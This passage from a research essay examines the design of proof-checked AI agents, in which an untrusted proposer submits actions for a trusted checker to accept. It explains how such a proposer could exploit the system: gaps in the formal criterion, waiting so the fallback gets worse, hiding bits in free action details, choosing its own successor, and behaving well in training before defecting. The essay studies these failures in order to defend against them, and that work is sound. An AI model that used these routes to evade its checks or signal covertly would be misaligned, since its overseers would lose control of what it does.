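This is a reason to be careful about choosing "do nothing" as the fallback. Doing nothing is a demanding standard when the situation is already good, but when a power grid is about to fail, it leads to a terrible outcome, so nearly any action passes. A better fallback would give the proposer less freedom to choose, but would also make it harder to find an action that passes.

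The analogy fails in two ways. First, voters know what they want, so an approved budget is at least as good for the deciding voter as the default, whereas the checker compares only formal scores and can accept an action that is far worse than the fallback by the intended goal. Second, a setter may be unsure which proposals voters will reject. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) finds that such a proposer may do best to offer a menu of options, from which the other side often gets its first choice. A proposer that can run its own copy of the checker has no such uncertainty and so no reason to offer a menu.

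### Silence and timing

A proposer can withhold a better action that it has found. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023), an agent can propose only available projects, but it can conceal some of them. If the principal had to choose a project whenever the agent proposed any, the agent would propose only its own favorite. A proof-checked agent is like that principal, because it must carry out whatever passes.

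The proposer can also make the fallback worse by waiting, which requires no proof. At noon, the fallback of leaving the greenhouse vents alone is worth 0.50, so the checker rejects any action that scores 0.20. If the proposer sends nothing and so many seedlings die by four o'clock that the fallback is worth only 0.15, an action that scores 0.20 will pass.

Designers might try to punish silence. The blog post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a hostile but brilliant problem solver that can communicate only through an automatic filter. The filter reports whether the solver has supplied a valid answer, and the owner destroys the solver if it hasn't. Because the filter can't distinguish a solver that found nothing from one that is withholding an answer, the scheme depends on the solver caring more about the punishment than about anything it could gain by staying silent. The scheme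 was later withdrawn because this part of the argument did not hold up.

### Details the criterion leaves free

Many accepted actions differ only in ways that don't affect the proof. Suppose the greenhouse has eight roof vents, each with 32 positions, and every combination meets the criterion. The proposer can then choose from 32⁸ = 2⁴⁰ variants, about a trillion. Someone who sees the vents can learn something from the proposer's choice.

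The number of variants limits how much information the proposer can convey. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) gives a standard theorem that a program with N possible outputs can pass on at most log2 N bits of information. So the vents can carry up to 40 bits per action. If the agent sets them every five minutes for a year, that comes to about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. The proposer reaches this limit only if it uses all the variants equally often and chooses them entirely according to what it wants to convey.

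If a proposal can take effect in any of 300 seconds, the choice of second can carry another 8.2 bits. The scheme in the blog post prevents this by always reporting after exactly ten minutes. The proof can also carry information if people read it or the agent stores it, but not if the checker discards it.

An observer who can influence the agent's inputs may learn more. For deterministic systems, *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) proves that the limit is the logarithm of the largest number of outputs the observer could see with any single strategy. An outsider who can warm a sensor could therefore create the conditions in which the most variants pass.

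Capacity doesn't measure harm, since even forty bits are useless to a proposer if nobody who sees the vents can act on them. A single bit can matter a great deal if it tells an accomplice when to act. People disagree about how much this matters in practice, especially for messages hidden in engineering designs. The criterion doesn't cover these details, which is what matters for the guarantee. A reader commenting on the blog post describes the danger as correct information whose "degrees of freedom besides correctness" have all been optimized against its recipient.

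### Choosing a successor

An action can also create another agent. Soares lists conditions under which a proof-checked agent can approve a successor of the same kind. It must be provable that the successor checks its actions against its own fallback, that its proof system is sound, and that its fallback is at least as good in expectation as the parent's. Soares puts no condition on the successor's proposer, so the current proposer can choose its own replacement, and the proof succeeds whichever one it picks.

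The condition on the fallback also leaves room for choice because it applies to an average over what the successor might observe. Suppose the parent's fallback is worth 0.50. A successor whose fallback is worth 0.51 on 99% of days and nothing on the other 1% passes, because its average is about 0.505. On that 1% of days, the successor compares every proposal with a fallback worth nothing, so its proposer has the most freedom. A proposer that can predict or influence when those days come could exploit this.

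### Sequences in which every step passes

In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extended their analysis to setters who exploit a sequence of elections. A series of votes can end at a policy that no voter wanted. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which three voters rank four policies from best to worst.

| Voter | Ranking |
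|---|---|
| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |

The current policy is z, and the agenda setter's favorite is w. The setter first proposes y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to z. It then proposes x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y, and finally w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. Each proposal wins a majority, but all three voters prefer the original policy, z, to w.

In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that a setter can exploit such cycles if voters consider only the vote in front of them. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues prove that voters' foresight doesn't necessarily prevent this. A setter who has enough rounds and can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote always gets its favorite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer.

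This kind of cycle can't occur if every step must leave a single fixed score at least as high as before, because the last state then can't score below the first. But it can occur when the criterion compares several measures. For example, if an action passes whenever it improves two measures out of three, the measures can take the place of the three voters.

A sequence of actions can also go wrong when the criterion is a single number, if that number covers only the near future. Suppose the greenhouse holds 1,000 seedlings and a tank with 100 units of water. On an ordinary day, 5% of the seedlings die, or 1% if the agent mists them with 25 units. A heat wave on day 5 will kill 5% of the seedlings if the agent can give them 50 units of water, and 90% if it can't. The fallback is to save the water for the heat wave. The proposer suggests misting on each of the first four days.

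| Day | Water before | Alive that evening: mist / fallback | Alive after day 5: mist, then fallback / fallback from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 990 / 950 | 806 / 774 |
| 2 | 75 | 980 / 941 | 840 / 806 |
| 3 | 50 | 970 / 931 | 92 / 840 |
| 4 | 25 | 961 / 922 | 96 / 92 |

If the criterion counts the seedlings alive that evening, all four actions pass. The tank is then empty when the heat wave comes, and 96 seedlings survive, whereas the fallback alone would have saved 774.

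If the criterion instead counts the seedlings alive after day 5, assuming that the agent follows the fallback from the next day on, the checker accepts the first two mistings and rejects the third. The agent can then follow the fallback to the end with 840 survivors. This works for any sequence. Let F(s) be the expected final utility if the agent follows the fallback from state s onward. Every accepted action has to satisfy

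E[F(next state)] ≥ F(current state)

so the expected value of F never falls, and the final utility is at least as high in expectation as if the agent had followed the fallback from the start.

The fourth row shows why the checker has to apply this criterion from the start. Once three mistings have used up the reserve, a fourth passes even the longer test, because the fallback can now save only 92 seedlings. The proposer has enabled more actions to pass by making the fallback worse, as it did when it stayed silent until four o'clock.

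Designers could also require the proposer to submit a plan for all five days, with one proof covering the whole plan. A plan to mist on the first two days would pass and a plan to mist on all four would fail, but the proposer would still choose among the plans that pass.

A criterion over whole policies protects only what its utility function counts, and only up to its time horizon. The fallback would have left 50 units in the tank after day 5, whereas the accepted sequence leaves none. If day 6 is also hot, the accepted sequence may be worse, despite its 840 survivors.

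### When latitude is harmless

The proposer's influence may not matter if every action the checker accepts is acceptable. The proposer may still get the action it prefers, but it can only choose among outcomes that the designers have agreed to tolerate. If every accepted action has an intended value of at least v, the agent achieves at least v whatever W is.

The premise is true exactly when the specification gap is closed, at least in the sense that every action that meets the criterion also meets the intended goal. If the greenhouse's formal utility included the village's water, the worst accepted action would be worth 0.50 instead of −1.10. Designers who wanted an action no worse than leaving the vents alone would then get one. If they wanted something close to the best available result, the criterion itself would still be wrong.

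The premise has to cover everything the proposer can vary. Each accepted action must be acceptable in every variant, including anything the variant communicates, at every time the proposer might submit it, and in combination with any other actions the proposer might get accepted. In the five-day example, each misting was acceptable alone, but the four together were a disaster.

If the designers can measure the intended value directly, delegation can work well. Ali, Mihm and Siga find that when the responder is fully informed, a larger choice of policies only makes agreement more likely. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) proves a stronger result for a principal who lets an agent examine n options and accepts the agent's proposal only if its value to the principal reaches a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the principal can expect at least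 half the value of searching n options without the agent, however different the agent's interests are.

Suppose there are ten options, each with a value to the principal drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the principal searched the options without the agent, it would get 0.91 on average. If it instead accepts any proposal worth at least 0.79, at least one option passes about 91% of the time, so the principal can expect at least 0.71 even from an agent that always proposes the worst option that passes.

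This bound depends on conditions that an untrusted proposer may not meet. The principal has to know how many options the agent examines. If the agent examined only one, the same threshold would yield about 0.19 on average, because the option would usually fail. The agent must also prefer having something accepted to having nothing accepted, so the bound gives no protection against a proposer that gains when nothing is accepted. Most importantly, the threshold has to apply to the principal's true value. If the checker sees only a formal score, the theorem guarantees only half of the best formal score, and a proposer that diverts the village's water easily meets that guarantee.

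## How hostile should the proposer be assumed to be?

If the criterion has a gap, designers can count on getting only the value of the worst proposal it accepts, whatever the proposer is like. Planning for that worst case means treating the proposer as an enemy, which may be far too pessimistic about a program that writes proofs.

Current descriptions of the design leave this question open. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies the design to programs that can inspect and modify themselves. Its version has a substrate (the program to be changed), a small trusted gate, and a proposer, which might be a person, a language model or a search algorithm. The proposer must submit each change with whatever evidence the gate requires.

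In one example, the substrate is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The gate accepts a change only with a proof that it is a conservative extension, which roughly means that everything that already worked still gives the same result. It accepts a change that makes a number multiply whatever follows it, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) is still 3. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result. Because (2 3 4) didn't work before, the gate would presumably also accept a rule that adds the numbers to give 9, which leaves the proposer to decide which rule the system gets.

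### Three models of the proposer

Designers can model the proposer's choice in three ways:

- A sampler submits a random member of the accepted set. The designers can expect the average intended value.
- An indifferent optimizer submits the member that ranks highest by some measure W that has nothing to do with the designers' intentions. They get the intended value of whatever action lies at that extreme.
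- An adversary submits the member with the lowest intended value, so they get the minimum.

In the greenhouse, the four accepted actions have an average intended value of 0.19, already below the fallback's 0.50. With an adversary, the intended value is −1.10. An indifferent optimizer may do better or worse than the sampler, depending on whether it happens to save electricity or moisten the soil.

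A larger accepted set shows how much the models can differ. Suppose 10,000 actions pass, of which 9,990 are harmless and worth 1 each to the designers, and 10 are harmful and worth −99 each. Suppose also that W is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, but its mean may be higher among the harmful actions.

| Proposer | Chance of a harmful action | Expected intended value |
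|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Indifferent optimizer, W unrelated to harm | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| Indifferent optimizer, W averages 1 higher among harmful actions | 3% | −1.9 |
| Indifferent optimizer, W averages 2 higher | 30% | −29 |
| Indifferent optimizer, W averages 3 higher | 86% | −85 |
| Adversary | 100% | −99 |

An indifferent optimizer can therefore be as harmless as a sampler or nearly as dangerous as an adversary. It is dangerous when harmful actions tend to score high on the quantity it maximizes. If W is the amount of water an action uses, for example, the actions that drain the village's supply will rank among the highest.

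Even the sampler is unsafe over many decisions. If it draws independently each time, the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 proposals is 63%. Harmful actions may also be common. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* raises the possibility that almost every cancer cure meeting some formal test would also wipe out humanity. In that case, even a cure drawn at random would probably do so.

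### Proofs from an enemy

The practice of assuming an adversary comes from computer security. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) considered how a computer's owner could safely run a program from an untrusted source. The owner publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The computer validates the proof once and can then run the program any number of times.

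Validation doesn't depend on who supplied the program. Necula considered digital signatures a weak alternative because even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. If someone tampers with the program or its proof, validation will usually fail, and if it succeeds, the altered program is still safe.

This strong result is possible because "safe" has a narrow meaning. One of Necula's examples is a function that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it to use only permitted memory locations and, if it finishes, to return an integer, but that integer doesn't have to be the right sum. A function that returned 0 for every list would pass, and so would one that ran forever.

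A hostile supplier can thus make the function useless but can't use it to read forbidden memory. That protection is reasonable for an owner who can delete a useless program. It is less adequate when the accepted program controls a power grid, because a wrong answer may do damage before anyone notices it.

Theorists of computation make an equally strong assumption in interactive proofs, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 1985. A trusted verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a powerful, untrusted prover to decide whether an input x belongs to a set S. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state the standard definition of soundness:

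If x ∉ S, then for every prover p′, P(verifier accepts x) ≤ ε

Here ε is the permitted chance of error. For a proof-checked agent, S is the set of actions that satisfy the formal criterion, and ε is zero if the axioms are true and the checker is perfect. "Every prover" includes hostile provers and ones far more capable than any that exist today.

The definition of soundness covers whether a claim is true but not which true claim the prover offers. In an interactive proof, x is fixed before the conversation begins, but in a proof-checked agent the proposer picks x. If S contains 10,000 actions, soundness excludes everything outside S but does not constrain the choice among the 10,000. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a blog post about quarantining a dangerous AI behind a filter, makes the same distinction. The AI can influence people by choosing among several answers, but it has no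 choice about what to send if the problem has a unique answer that the filter can verify.

Hammond and Adam-Day train neural networks to act as verifiers and want them to be reliable in the worst case, not only on average. One of their methods adds an adversary that searches for inputs the verifier will misjudge. This helps when the verifier makes mistakes. If every verdict is already correct, the adversary finds nothing, but a hostile proposer can still pick the worst action in S.

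Interactive proofs can also be zero-knowledge, which means that the verifier learns only whether x belongs to S. This doesn't stop a hostile proposer from passing on other information. As Hammond and Adam-Day point out, zero knowledge is a property of the prover, unlike soundness, which is a property of the verifier. A hostile prover doesn't have to follow the zero-knowledge procedure, and even if it did, its choice of x could still carry a message.

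### How a proposer could acquire its own goal

An outside supplier may have obvious reasons to be hostile, but designers who build their own proposer presumably don't intend to make it hostile. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how it could turn out hostile anyway, and *Embedded Agency* gives a short version of the argument.

Machine learning searches through many possible programs for one that performs well. If the search is powerful and the problem is hard enough, the program it finds may itself be a search that optimizes something. Hubinger and colleagues call such a program a mesa-optimizer and the original search the base optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective has to produce good results on the training examples, or the base optimizer would not have selected it, but that objective can still differ from the one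 used in training.

Suppose designers train a proposer by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts a proof. Proofs about predictable surroundings are usually shorter, so training might produce a proposer that favors predictability for its own sake. Nobody would notice this preference while the proposer can suggest only small adjustments to the vents, but once it can propose replacing the irrigation system, it might choose the most predictable arrangement that still keeps half the seedlings alive.

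Such a proposer is an indifferent optimizer, but it could become an adversary if it can recognize that it is in training. It may then submit actions that the designers like until training ends, to protect its chance to pursue its own objective later. *Embedded Agency* gives a simple example of why a good record may not rule this out. Among programs of a given length that print 1 for some time and then print 0, where 0 means catastrophe, the longest wait before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of the length. No practical trial period can therefore prove that an arbitrary program will never print 0.

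That result is about the worst case over all programs, but designers don't set out to pick the worst program. A program found by ordinary training could be much less likely to contain a delayed disaster. But designers would need some reason to think so beyond the proposer's good behavior so far.

A difference in ability between a system's parts is another reason for caution. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) defines a design as robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on its parts having similar capabilities. Its example is a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the other part, it may find plans that exploit that part's weaknesses.

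A proof-checked agent is unequal by design, since the checker stays small while the proposer grows. One reader objected that engineers would probably train the proposer and checker the same way, giving them similar abilities, and that may be true of many other systems. Proof checking handles the inequality very well where logic is concerned, because a stronger proposer still can't make an invalid proof valid. The criterion has no such protection, because it stays the same while the proposer gets better at finding unusual actions that satisfy it.

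*Embedded Agency* recommends against relying on outsmarting an agent's intelligent parts without a strong explanation of why this is always possible. Soundness explains why the checker will reject false proofs. Designers who rely on the criterion to exclude every harmful action need a separate explanation of why it will do so, and the machine-checked systems with mistaken specifications suggest that one will be hard to find.

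### Declining to run the search

A different response is that designers who need to assume an adversary have already made a mistake. *Non-adversarial principle*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI, proposes that designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to harm them. If they don't want an AI to use the internet, they should first try to build one that wouldn't use it even if it had access. They may still disconnect the AI from the internet, but their plan shouldn't depend on that.

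The principle treats security measures as a backup, like the containment building around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts, though they don't expect it to. If designers plan for a search to run and find nothing, they are relying on having thought of every class of strategy the search might cover. Even if they have, they will have used computing power on a search that would have hurt them if it had succeeded.

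Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two ways to follow the principle. The designers can align the AI well enough that they wouldn't mind if its search succeeded, or they can avoid running the search in that domain. They should try to make a harmful search find nothing only if both of these fail. A proof-checked agent with an unexamined proposer depends on this last option, which fails when a harmful action, such as diverting the village's water, satisfies the criterion, because the search then succeeds and the checker lets the action through.

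This criticism targets the claim that the checker makes the proposer's motives irrelevant. Designers could accept the criticism and still keep the checker as a second safeguard around a proposer they had good reason to trust, since Arbital also recommends keeping backup measures.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows how to build such a proposer. Arbital calls implementing its principle a major open problem, because a useful search often includes other searches that the designers would prefer not to run. A clever enough AI that looks for any way to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being switched off before it gets there. In the greenhouse, a search for "any action that provably keeps at least half the seedlings alive" likewise includes a search for ways to take water from the village. To exclude that search, the designers would have to include the village in the goal, which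 they didn't think to do.

The comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, an online essay, contain a sharper version of this dispute. One side argued that choosing the highest-rated of all possible plans is wasteful, because the agent would spend effort finding plans that fool its own evaluation, then more effort making the evaluation resist them. A person going to the store considers perhaps three plans and doesn't look for ones that would corrupt their judgment. An agent that understood this could avoid dangerous parts of the search.

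Critics replied that AI developers will want the benefits of planning, and that a system that searches less could lose to one that searches more. They also pointed out that humans already limit their thinking this way and still join cults and invent destructive ideologies. If dangerous ideas are common enough, even a restricted search will find them. The opponents of exhaustive search accepted that some risk would remain, but asked for a quantitative estimate of it. In the table above, the size of that risk depends mainly on how many accepted actions are harmful and how strongly W is related to harm, and neither side had measurements of anything comparable.

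### The cost of preparing for the worst

Assuming an adversary as a precaution makes the designers' task harder, because one harmful action in the accepted set is then as bad as a thousand, whereas designers who assume a sampler only need harmful actions to be rare.

Suppose the designers add a second formal test that gives each of the 10,000 accepted actions a danger score and rejects those above a cutoff. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and they average 0 for harmless actions and 3 for harmful ones. The two groups overlap, so no cutoff separates them perfectly.

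| Aim | Cutoff | Harmless actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 harmful action left in 10,000, enough for a sampler | 1.7 | 4% |
| 99% chance that none of the 10 harmful actions passes | −0.1 | 54% |
| 99% chance that none passes, with 1,000 harmful actions in a million | −1.3 | 90% |

The second and third rows have the same proportion of harmful actions and the same quality of test. The third row needs a stricter criterion because it has more harmful actions, any one of which could pass the test. People want these agents for problems with an astronomical number of possible actions, so a criterion strict enough for an adversary might reject nearly everything useful.

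Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents an extreme case of this trade-off in a dialogue. Alice keeps adding restrictions to a question-answering AI until it can only supply proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless. He estimates that such a machine would have advanced his field by only a week or a month, because the hard part is thinking of the right theorems. When Alice suggests letting the AI choose the theorems, he objects that this would give it many ways to influence future AI designs.

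Bob's estimate concerns one field, and Alice fairly points out that the machine might advance mathematics by two centuries. In some engineering problems, too, people know exactly what they want to prove. Still, a proof-checked agent is supposed to find actions that its designers haven't thought of, so it needs the freedom that worries Bob.

If designers choose a criterion that is robust to an adversary, they don't have to know anything about the proposer or repeat the analysis when they install a new one. A criterion that is safe only for a sampler could become dangerous when the proposer is upgraded, even if the checker and the criterion stay the same.

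### A theorem prover with no stake in the outcome

Many people find it odd to call a theorem prover hostile, since it manipulates symbols and its task doesn't involve the outside world. Kaj Sotala remarked in a discussion called *The Friendly AI Game* that an AI without information about the world could be a very good theorem prover, but couldn't tell anyone how to make a lot of money. Wei Dai questioned whether someone who wants only short proofs of theorems needs a general AI. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) distinguishes systems that answer questions in a specific domain from a superintelligence that only answers questions. People call both "oracles", but there is much less reason to attribute plans to the domain-specific systems.

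In pure mathematics, the proposer's ignorance of the world is a good reason not to assume it is an adversary. This reason is weaker for an agent that acts, because its theorems are about the world. The proposer needs a model of a greenhouse to prove that opening the roof vents will help the seedlings, and a description of a national grid to prove something about the grid. The better the model, the more the proposer can learn from it. Designers therefore can't give the proposer an accurate world model and keep it ignorant of the world, unless they show it only a small part of the model for each task.

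A proposer with no stake in the outcome may still search for actions that satisfy the criterion rather than sample actions at random. This search can find the same gaps as a hostile one, because whether an action satisfies the criterion doesn't depend on why the proposer looked for it. For example, a preference for moist soil led to diverting the village's water.

According to Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Schmidhuber once suggested that the goal of improving the compression of sensory data would lead a machine to do science and create art. Both can increase compression, but a machine with no hostility to art could still prefer to build devices that emit encrypted streams of zeros and then reveal the key. This would score far higher, because data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing.

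The short essay *Where does adversarial pressure come from?* presents a skeptic who agrees that a misaligned superintelligence would exploit any specification but asks why anyone would have one. Its answer is that safety assumptions fail because they are false, not because someone breaks them. A system that gets better at working out what is true is more likely to run into the cases where an assumption is false, whatever its design.

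A false assumption does harm only if the system acts in a situation where the assumption matters, and a proposer that sticks to ordinary actions may never reach such a situation. The essay raises the possibility of a generator that suggests plans similar to past ones. A designer who could verify that a proposer works this way could reasonably assume something less hostile than an adversary, but the proposer would miss many of the unforeseen improvements that people want it to find.

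An indifferent optimizer still differs from an adversary. It exploits a gap only if the exploit scores well on W, so most gaps may never cause trouble. Fixing gaps as they show up in use can also work, because the optimizer doesn't try to hide them. An adversary looks for whichever gap does the most damage, may wait until an exploit will succeed, and can combine several harmless-looking actions. Designers who expect an indifferent optimizer can concentrate on the gaps that simple or high-scoring actions will reveal, but those who expect an adversary have to close every gap.

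### Evidence about a particular proposer

A proposer's training gives some indication of how hostile to assume it is. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses AI systems that help train or monitor a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit such a helper if the helper's output is its training signal, or if it has become aware of its own situation. It is less likely to do so if it pursues a goal largely independent of what the helper reports. By this reasoning, designers should worry more about a proposer trained for years on the checker's verdicts than about one that learned to prove textbook theorems and was never rewarded for getting an action accepted.

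METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in 2026 that some models had gamed their evaluations. This is evidence against treating every capable proposer as a sampler, but it doesn't clearly show hostility, because a system that had only learned to pursue high scores could do the same.

An experiment could distinguish the two. Testers would give a proposer two versions of the greenhouse problem, both with a planted gap. The extra water would come from the village's drinking supply in one version and from an ornamental fountain in the other. The proposer's background information would include this difference, but the formal criterion would not, so the accepted actions, their scores and their proofs would be identical. The testers would then compare how often the proposer diverts the water in each version.

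If the proposer takes the water as often as random choice among accepted actions would, it resembles a sampler. If it does so more often, but equally often whether the water supplies the village or a fountain, it is probably optimizing something unrelated to the village. If it takes the water more often when people will go thirsty, that would be strong evidence of an adversary. If it drains the fountain but leaves the village's water alone, it has apparently learned something about the intended goal that the designers forgot to write down.

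Favorable results would be much weaker evidence than unfavorable ones, because an adversary that recognized the test could drain both supplies equally often or drain neither. The sample would also have to be very large. If a proposer exploited no gaps in 3,000 independent tests, the testers could be about 95% confident that it exploits gaps less than 0.1% of the time. But a grid controller that acts every five minutes could still carry out up to 105 harmful actions a year at that rate, assuming the proposer behaves in use as it did in the tests.

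A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* was ambivalent about requiring robustness to relative scale, because strong empirical evidence is often available. That ambivalence is reasonable if the proposer is indifferent and its abilities change slowly, since designers can learn something about the next version from each test. It is less reasonable if a new version can find actions the old one never reached, or can tell when someone is testing it.

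The answer also depends on how much harm the worst accepted action could do. If a proposer controls only the greenhouse's roof vents, the designers can treat it as a sampler or an indifferent optimizer, watch what it does, and accept losing some seedlings if they are wrong. If it controls a national grid, they would need very good evidence to assume anything milder than an adversary, and the tests described here could not provide it.

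## Choosing at random instead of letting the proposer choose

When harmful actions are rare in the accepted set, a random draw is far safer than an adversary's choice. Designers who can't tell how hostile a proposer is could still rely on it to find actions and prove that they pass, but choose among those actions at random. They would then have to decide which actions the draw should favor and keep the proposer from rigging the draw.

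### Taylor's quantilizer

In a 2016 paper, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which chooses actions at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) had announced and summarized her paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions that the designers trust to be mostly harmless. For example, the distribution might describe how likely a human operator is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by formal utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draws one of those actions in proportion to its base probability. When q is 1, it simply samples from the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution includes.

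Suppose gardeners who find the greenhouse at 34 °C leave the vents alone 40% of the time, open one vent 35% of the time, open all the roof vents 24.9% of the time and divert the village's water 0.1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 keeps the two highest-scoring actions, which are diverting the water and opening all the roof vents. It opens the roof vents 99.6% of the time and diverts the water 0.4% of the time, whereas a maximizer would always divert the water.

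The diversion is four times as likely as under the base distribution, and four is the most that q = 0.25 allows. Let γ(a) be the base probability of an action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of taking it, and c(a) its cost according to the intended goal, which is zero or more. Taylor's theorem is

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / q

The proof uses the lemma Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, as stated in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019). An action wholly within the top fraction has probability γ(a)/q, an action on the boundary has less, and an action below it has probability zero. Since c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality, and summing over all actions gives the theorem.

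The designers don't need to know the cost function to use this result. If the gardeners rarely harm the village, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most ten times as much harm as they do on average, even if the designers forgot about the village. Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a better guarantee of this kind. According to MIRI, a quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficing agent to build a maximizer, if that action is very rare in the base distribution.

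The guarantee depends on costs never being negative. Suppose half of the gardeners' actions have an unmeasured benefit of 10 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 10. The average cost is zero, but if all the harmful actions have higher formal scores than the beneficial ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 10 units of harm every time. Carey proves that if unmeasured benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee.

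Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward instead of for moving ahead. Agents trained to maximize the flawed scores got poor true scores in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, quantilizers did clearly better in the hopping task but somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theorem's conditions held. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, so these results are better evidence of how hard quantilizers are to build than of whether the theorem is right.

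### Sampling from what the checker accepts

A quantilizer fixes the fraction q and lets the threshold fall where it may. A proof-checked agent has a fixed criterion, so the fraction depends on how much of the base distribution passes. Let p be the probability that an action drawn from the base distribution is in the accepted set. If the agent keeps drawing until an action passes, the probability that it carries out an accepted action a is

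P(a | accepted) = γ(a) / p

The same proof then shows that the expected cost is at most 1/p times that of the base distribution. In terms of optimization pressure, n = log2(1/p) bits of selection can multiply the expected cost by at most 2^n.

The gardeners' habits show how the chance of taking the village's water grows as the designers raise the threshold.

| Required score | Share of the base distribution that passes (p) | Chance of diverting the water |
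|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 60% | 0.17% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.1% | 100% |

The cost reaches its limit in every row because the diversion always passes. In the last row, the diversion is the only action that passes, so choosing at random doesn't help.

Now suppose that an action from the base distribution causes a catastrophe one time in a million and that p is 0.001. The chance that the agent's action causes one is at most 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻³, or one in a thousand. The exact risk is

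base risk × s / p

where s is the probability that a catastrophic action from the base distribution passes. If catastrophic actions pass no more often than others, s is also 0.001 and the risk stays at one in a million. If they all pass, it rises to one in a thousand. Designers who don't know what their criterion leaves out can't estimate s, so they have to plan for the higher figure.

The bound becomes useless when p falls to the level of the base risk. If both are one in a million, the bound allows a catastrophe probability of 1, because every action that passes might be catastrophic.

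### Repeated choices

A one-in-a-thousand risk may be acceptable for a single action, but it adds up quickly for a grid controller that acts every five minutes. To keep the yearly risk to 1% when p is 0.001, the designers would need a base distribution that causes a catastrophe at most about once in ten billion actions.

If harm requires a combination of actions, the factor compounds. Each choice can multiply an action's probability by 1/p, so n choices can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by (1/p)ⁿ. Misting four days in a row emptied the greenhouse's tank before a heat wave. If gardeners mist on one day in 1,000, independently each day, the probability that they mist on four given days is one in a trillion. But if misting is the only action that passes, p is 0.001 and the agent mists every day.

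| Number of choices | Largest factor for a sequence, with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 million |
| 4 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 10³⁰ |

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One remedy is to draw a whole plan at once, so that the factor 1/p applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, an online article, extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the resulting policy. Drawing a whole plan helps if the criterion concerns the plan's overall result. If each of ten actions must still pass separately with probability 0.001, the share of plans that pass is 10⁻³⁰, which is no better than drawing the actions one at a time.

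*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) limits the total cost in a different way. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of letting a trusted policy finish the task. The agent may choose its own actions only while the sum stays below a budget. Otherwise the trusted policy takes over permanently. This keeps the expected total cost within the budget however many choices the agent makes. But the method only limits costs that the designers have specified, and they never thought of the village's water. A quantilizer's guarantee is weaker over many choices, but it covers costs that nobody has specified.

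### Drawing through an untrusted solver

The designers can't rely on the proposer to choose at random, because they can't tell from an action how the proposer picked it. They could instead draw actions from the base distribution themselves and ask the proposer to prove that each one passes. If p is 0.001, they would need about 1,000 draws for each action the agent takes. If only one action in a trillion passes, this method is infeasible.

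*Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank, 1998) solves a very similar problem, which is to choose a solution to a puzzle so that every solution is equally likely. A quick program can check any proposed solution, and a powerful solver, called an oracle, truthfully answers questions about whether solutions of a given kind exist. In a proof-checked agent, the solutions are accepted actions and the proposer would serve as the oracle.

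The method uses a hash function, which assigns each possible action to a cell in a way that looks random. Suppose each action is a string of n bits.

1. If no more than 2n² actions pass, the solver lists them all and the designers pick one at random.
2. Otherwise the designers draw a random hash function that divides the actions into a small number of cells, and ask whether any cell contains 2n² or more accepted actions. If so, they double the number of cells, draw a new hash function and ask again.
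3. Once no cell is too full, they choose one cell at random, and the solver lists every accepted action in it.
4. They draw a random number from 1 to 2n². If the list has an action with that number, they take it. If not, the attempt fails and they start again.

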